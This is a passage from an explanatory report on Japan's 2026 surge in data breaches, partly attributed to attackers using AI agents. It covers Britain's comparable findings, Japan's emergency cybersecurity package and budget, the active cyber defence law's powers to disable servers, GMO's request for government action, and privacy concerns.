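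Ueno and Sugiura may both be right, because they are explaining different things. Better tools help explain why more companies suffered breaches in 2026 than in 2025. The missing check, rather than the tools, would explain why a thief robbed one stationery chain but failed to rob its competitor, since the thief could use the same tools on both.

Ueno's point is more useful to companies, because they can add the missing check but cannot stop criminals from using AI. But a company that had the same security in both years was probably in more danger in 2026. Managers who hear only that the faults are old may wrongly conclude that the risk has not changed.

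### Comparison with Britain

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. According to Martin, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* named ARTEX as the tool getting the most attention. ARTEX was also reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

The NCSC found that the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. It linked the low cost to open models and illegal resellers of AI access. CrowdStrike's suspect in South Korea probably used such a reseller.

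The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC believed that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also said that current agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although later tools may be quieter. This matches Sejiyama's description of attacks in Japan that overloaded servers or set off messages to customers.

The NCSC said the AI tools offered nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already do, but Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike had credited AI with everything the South Korean suspect achieved. They were probably thinking of different attackers, since a tool that only saves time for an experienced criminal can give a beginner abilities that would otherwise take years to learn.

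British officials took some time to notice the rise. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, much as Kawaguchi did in Japan. Software makers were already fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise to September. Attackers may have reached Britain later than Japan, or British organisations may have taken longer to notice them.

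The British experience counts against any explanation based only on Japan's language or its old computers. But Martin gives no number of British breaches to compare with Macnica's, so it does not show that the two countries suffered equally.

Japan may look less safe than other countries partly because of what its organisations announce. JOGMEC, for example, published a notice that 8,500 email addresses might have leaked. A country whose organisations kept quiet about such cases would look safer than Japan even if it had the same number of intrusions.

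But some attackers clearly concentrated on Japan. Almost all the targets on GMO Cybersecurity's first server were Japanese, as were at least 16 of the 19 in Trend Micro's case A. Nobody has found out why these attackers chose Japan.

Successful attacks in Japan may have led to more attacks there. Suppose the developer of the stationery chain's app also built apps for 30 other Japanese shops and left out the same check each time. An attacker who had broken into the chain's app would have good reason to try the same method on the other 30. Sejiyama believes that attackers reused successful methods on similar sites. If so, Japan could have had many breaches even if its websites were no weaker, on average, than Britain's.

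## How did the government respond?

In early October 2026 the government issued warnings, and on 6 November it adopted an emergency package. Under the package, the government will send experts to organisations under attack and improve its own systems, but companies that hold personal data face few new duties. Since 1 October the police and the Self-Defense Forces have also had the power to break into attackers' servers and disable them. GMO asked the government to use this power, but the government does not appear to have announced any such operation by early December.

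### Plans made before the surge

In May the government adopted Project YATA-Shield, a plan to prepare for AI models that can find software flaws. According to the health ministry's slides, *Project YATA-Shield*, the plan included warnings to software makers, technical help from Japan's AI Safety Institute and closer cooperation with foreign governments and technology companies. It focused on government bodies and critical infrastructure, starting with finance. Many of the organisations that lost data in the autumn were shops, restaurants and membership services, which were not its main focus.

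On 31 July, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers that cyberattacks "will not wait for our preparations". She ordered that the new powers be ready by 1 October, according to her office.

### The party's "state of emergency"

On 9 October, Masaaki Taira, an official of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space" at an emergency meeting of the party's cybersecurity headquarters. His description had no legal force, so it gave ministers no extra powers and companies no new duties.

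The National Cybersecurity Office's instructions from the same day covered basic precautions, such as updating software, using strong passwords and tightening security among suppliers. They included a warning that attackers had posed as people defending against cyberattacks, as Stanciuc reported. The economy ministry issued its own notice that day, asking businesses to take care and share information, according to the office's list of official warnings.

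The party then drew up proposals, which Taira's group put to Takaichi on 23 October. The main proposal was a "cyber response headquarters" led by the prime minister's office, according to 日本時事新聞's *自民サイバー戦略本部、高市首相に提言* (2026). This appears to be the task force that Martins described. The party also wanted the government to consider using data on communications within Japan. The internal affairs minister promised to use a study group and the next budget request to take up five proposals addressed to that ministry.

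Three days later Takaichi held the first meeting of a new group of ministers on cybersecurity. The party's headquarters still did not exist on 6 November, and Takaichi did not mention it in her remarks on the package that day.

### What is in the emergency package?

Ministers had 11 days to write the emergency cybersecurity package. The government acknowledged in it that basic security had been inadequate in many of the recent breaches, according to *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026). It listed much the same faults at victims and their contractors as the National Cybersecurity Office had on 5 November. It added that AI now lets attackers exploit such gaps quickly and on a large scale.

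The table draws on 日本時事新聞's *国家サイバー統括室に「アウトリーチ・チーム」発足* (2026) and web engineer Jxck's *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* (2026), which both describe the official document in detail.

| Measure | Who must act | Deadline | Status on 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach Team, to contact organisations at risk | National Cybersecurity Office | November | Launched on 27 November |
| "Top gun" team of penetration testers | Information-technology Promotion Agency | November | Launch not confirmed |
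| Manuals and tools for finding hidden intrusions | National Cybersecurity Office | Around the end of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Revised guidelines on protecting personal data | Personal Information Protection Commission | January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Public-private cyber rescue squad | Government and private specialists | By March 2027 | Not yet due |
| Joint Response Team for the gravest attacks | National Cybersecurity Office, ministries, police and Self-Defense Forces | By March 2027 | Not yet due |
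| More help for small firms | Economy ministry | "Promptly" | No date given |

The rescue squad and the Joint Response Team would both help after an attack. Victims can request the squad, but it would go only where the need was especially great and urgent. The joint team is for attacks that threaten lives, national security or the economy, and it needs the victim's consent. It is partly meant to spare victims from answering the same questions for several agencies. The police will add a "Fast Forensic Force" to preserve logs soon after an attack.

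Small firms are more likely to use an existing service, the Cybersecurity Help Team, through which specialist companies help with the first response. The package adds help with recovery and backups. Jxck expects ordinary web businesses to be most likely to use this part of the package. The government has also expanded its free advice services, and on 30 October it opened a website that lists them.

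The government also wants more security and cloud companies to join the Cyber Council, which it uses to share information with businesses about attacks. It plans to speed up discussions on forcing internet providers to block websites that display stolen personal data.

Neither account mentions new fines or other penalties. Most of the deadlines apply to government bodies, and a company that has never tested its website has no deadline for doing so.

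#### Where the money goes

The cabinet released 9.96 billion yen from its reserve fund on 6 November. 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示* (2026) gives the division:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Police Agency | 4.12 billion yen | Equipment, software licences and training |
| Digital Agency | 3.80 billion yen | Security of the agency's systems |
| Cabinet Secretariat | 2.04 billion yen | Using AI to test important government systems |

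About 3.45 billion yen of the Digital Agency's share will go to repairing and protecting the Government Solution Service, the shared system whose breach the agency announced in September, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府、サイバー対策に予備費約100億円* (2026). That is more than a third of the roughly 10 billion yen in reserve funds.

None of the money goes directly to companies to secure their websites, though they may benefit from better police investigations. Takaichi described the 10 billion yen as the amount needed immediately and told ministers to arrange the rest. The government had not published a total cost when it adopted the package.

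### The Outreach Team

The Outreach Team is the first of the new teams known to have started work. It has dozens of officials from the National Cybersecurity Office, who use intelligence from private firms and friendly countries to decide which companies to contact. They will approach companies that have been attacked or seem likely to be attacked next, according to *Japan Govt Launches Unit to Advise Firms on Cyber Threats* (2026).

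Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, said the team would look for suspicious emails and for faults in websites and systems. It would also ask whether the organisation was checking for vulnerabilities and managing its systems properly. The team can help arrange threat hunting, a search for undetected intrusions. It is unclear whether the officials will do the search themselves.

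A team of this size can reach only a small share of the companies at risk. The privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October. If the team had 30 officials working in pairs, and each pair helped two organisations a week, it would need more than six months to help that many organisations. Furukawa explained the team's size by saying that organisations receiving help also need staff to deal with it.

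日本時事新聞 found that the government had not published how it would choose organisations, whether they could refuse a check or what would happen to the results. The government had also not explained how a company could confirm that a call came from the team. It had warned in October about attackers posing as defenders, so staff at the stationery chain would need a safe way to verify the identity of anyone who rang offering to inspect its server on the government's behalf.

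### What does the active cyber defence law allow?

Parliament passed two laws on active cyber defence in May 2025. The first deals with reporting attacks and collecting communications data, and the second lets the authorities disable attackers' servers. Only some of these powers were in force during the surge:

| Power or duty | In force from |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure operators must report attacks | 1 October 2026 |
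| The government and businesses share information through a council | 1 October 2026 |
| Police and the Self-Defense Forces may disable attackers' servers | 1 October 2026 |
| The government may collect communications data | 22 November 2027 |

In October 2026 the authorities could therefore disable a server but not yet use the law's monitoring powers to find one, so they had to rely on police investigations, victims' reports and information from security firms or other countries.

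#### Reporting attacks

The duty to report applies to government-designated infrastructure operators in sectors including electricity, gas, water, railways, telecommunications and finance. It does not cover restaurants and ordinary online shops, but they must still report leaks of personal data to the privacy regulator.

A designated operator must make a first report "promptly" and a fuller one within 30 days of noticing an attack. On 6 November, Takaichi asked for reports of attacks to reach the National Cybersecurity Office within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest. This aim did not itself change the rules. 日本時事新聞 argued that the government should add a deadline in hours to the rules, because operators may interpret "promptly" differently. The first report need only contain what the operator already knows, so a short deadline would not require a finished investigation.

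#### Monitoring communications

From November 2027, the government will be able to collect communications data under agreements with infrastructure operators and others, and in some cases without consent. The Cabinet Secretariat's outline of the bills describes automatic selection of "mechanical information", meaning details such as internet addresses and times. Officials are not supposed to read the text of people's messages. An independent body must review the collection in advance and keep inspecting it.

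The law targets communications that cross Japan's borders or pass through the country. In 2024, 99.4% of the attack traffic that the police observed came from foreign internet addresses, according to the National Cybersecurity Office's 2025 guide to the laws. But an attacker abroad can work through a hacked computer in Japan, so the traffic reaching the victim may be entirely domestic. This helps explain why the Liberal Democratic Party wants the government to consider using domestic data too.

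Takaichi has asked Furukawa to consider revising the law so that the government can learn more about attacks on Japan. According to the prime minister's office, she also gave instructions to study how the National Cybersecurity Office could analyse suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already does for government bodies. An opposition leader, Yuichiro Tamaki, has called for an "Active Cyber Defence 2.0".

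#### Disabling a server

The police may disable a server when the need is urgent and leaving it alone could cause serious harm to people's lives, bodies or property. For example, they might stop or delete an attack program running on it.

They normally need prior approval from an independent supervisory commission. If there is no time, they may act and notify the commission afterwards. When a server may be abroad, only National Police Agency officers can carry out the operation, and the agency must consult the foreign minister first.

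The prime minister can also order the Self-Defense Forces to act alongside the police when an exceptionally sophisticated and organised attack from abroad targets important computers, such as those of the government and infrastructure operators.

### GMO's request

On 24 October GMO Internet Group asked the government to trace, block and neutralise the infrastructure of the attackers who had broken into its rented trading servers. According to Stan, GMO said this would be the first use of the new powers. GMO is not a designated infrastructure operator.

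That probably rules out an order to the Self-Defense Forces, but not necessarily police action, which depends on the harm. The attackers were making trades with customers' money and threatening to make more, so GMO could reasonably argue that property was in serious and urgent danger.

How much an operation would have achieved is less clear. GMO had shut down the rented servers three days earlier. If the police had found and disabled a computer the attackers were using to place orders, those orders would have stopped, but the attackers could have kept copies of the customers' logins and started again from another computer. Closing every open session and changing the passwords would have been a more lasting remedy.

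#### The government's answer

Takaichi came closest to answering publicly on 26 October, at the first ministers' meeting, though she did not mention GMO. The prime minister's office quotes her as saying that once the government had established the facts of an attack, it would choose from every option, including neutralisation. Establishing the facts is important because investigators must know which server to disable and what else it is used for.

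The next day, the internal affairs ministry asked telecoms companies to block a website thought to belong to GMO's attackers, according to press reports that Hayashi (2026) cites in *総務省、GMO攻撃者サイトの「ブロッキング」を通信各社に要請*. The attackers published one customer's information the same day.

Blocking is much weaker than neutralisation because the website stays online and the telecoms company only stops its own customers from opening it. People outside Japan, and anyone in Japan who connects through a foreign network, can still read the stolen data, but a block could reduce the number of people who see it.

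The police may have taken other steps in secret. Announcing an operation could show the attackers which of their servers the police had found.

### Objections to the government's powers

Some social media users accused GMO of shifting the blame to the state, as Okada (2026) reported in *GMO熊谷代表「社内ホワイトハッカーが事前に指摘」も対策遅れ、国に「能動的サイバー防御」要請*. GMO's delay in acting on its own hackers' warnings is a good reason for it to pay compensation, but it doesn't justify refusing police help, because the customers whose money was at risk had not caused the problem.

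#### Privacy

Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, which both monitoring and blocking affect. To block a website, a telecoms company has to check which sites its customers are trying to reach, including those not looking for stolen data.

Officials have responded to concerns about monitoring mainly by saying that the law limits what they can collect and that an independent body will supervise them. The government's draft policy for applying the law has a section on respecting the secrecy of communications. The written safeguards are substantial, but nobody can judge how well they work until collection starts in late 2027. Ministers are already considering wider powers, more than a year before they can use the first ones.

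#### Striking the wrong server

Attackers often work through other people's computers. Suppose a hacker breaks into a hospital's server abroad and uses it to attack the stationery chain. In the chain's logs, the attack would seem to come from the hospital. If Japanese police disabled the server without knowing what else it did, they could stop the hospital's appointments, and the hacker might move to another machine. The foreign government might also object to Japanese police entering a computer on its territory.

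Prior approval and consultation with the foreign minister are meant to prevent such mistakes. Takaichi also told Furukawa to work closely with allies and foreign agencies, which might be able to identify a server's owner or ask the owner to remove the attacker. The exception for urgent cases is the weakest point because it lets officials act without prior approval when they have the least time to check the target.

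### Do the measures address the weaknesses?

Jxck welcomed the decision to put basic precautions first, since design mistakes and outdated software had caused many of the known breaches. The package is less clear about who will make companies take those precautions.

| Weakness | Main measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Untested websites and apps | Penetration testers, training for security firms | A duty on companies to test |
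| Excessive API permissions | Official warnings, penetration tests | A specific standard or deadline |
| Data concentrated at service providers | Deleting unneeded data, chip-based identity checks | Rules aimed at large providers |
| Disclosures that give no cause | Faster reports, preservation of logs | A duty to explain the cause publicly |

The "top gun" team will use advanced AI to run penetration tests on websites and apps. It will also train testers at private security firms and give them tools, which may matter more than its own tests because those firms can reach many more companies. But companies will still have to pay these firms, and those least likely to test their websites may also be the least likely to ask for help.

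A good penetration test should find an API with excessive permissions, which gives users data they should not see. The Outreach Team's checks seem less suited to finding one. Officials could check the stationery chain and find no suspicious emails, no website faults and no missing patches, yet its server might still give Ms Sato's profile to a stranger.

**Data at service providers.** The privacy regulator's new guidelines are due to encourage companies to delete personal data they no longer need. This could be one of the most useful measures, because intruders cannot steal data that a company has already deleted. The government also supports wider use of identity checks that read a card's chip, which would give companies less reason to collect pictures of licences.

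Neither measure would have helped GoQSystem much, which holds recent orders because its clients need them. The government recognises that weak contractors are part of the problem, and it wants more cloud companies in the Cyber Council. But sharing information about attacks does not separate one client's data from another's, or limit how much an intruder can copy. GMO's case also shows that a provider can have thousands of customers and still not be under the strictest duty to report.

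Most of the victims in Sejiyama's tally did not say publicly how the attackers got in. Quicker reports and better-preserved logs should help the government find out, and it intends to turn what it learns into advice. But a victim could meet every reporting deadline and still tell the public only that it had suffered "unauthorised access", so other companies would depend on the government to pass on the useful details in time.
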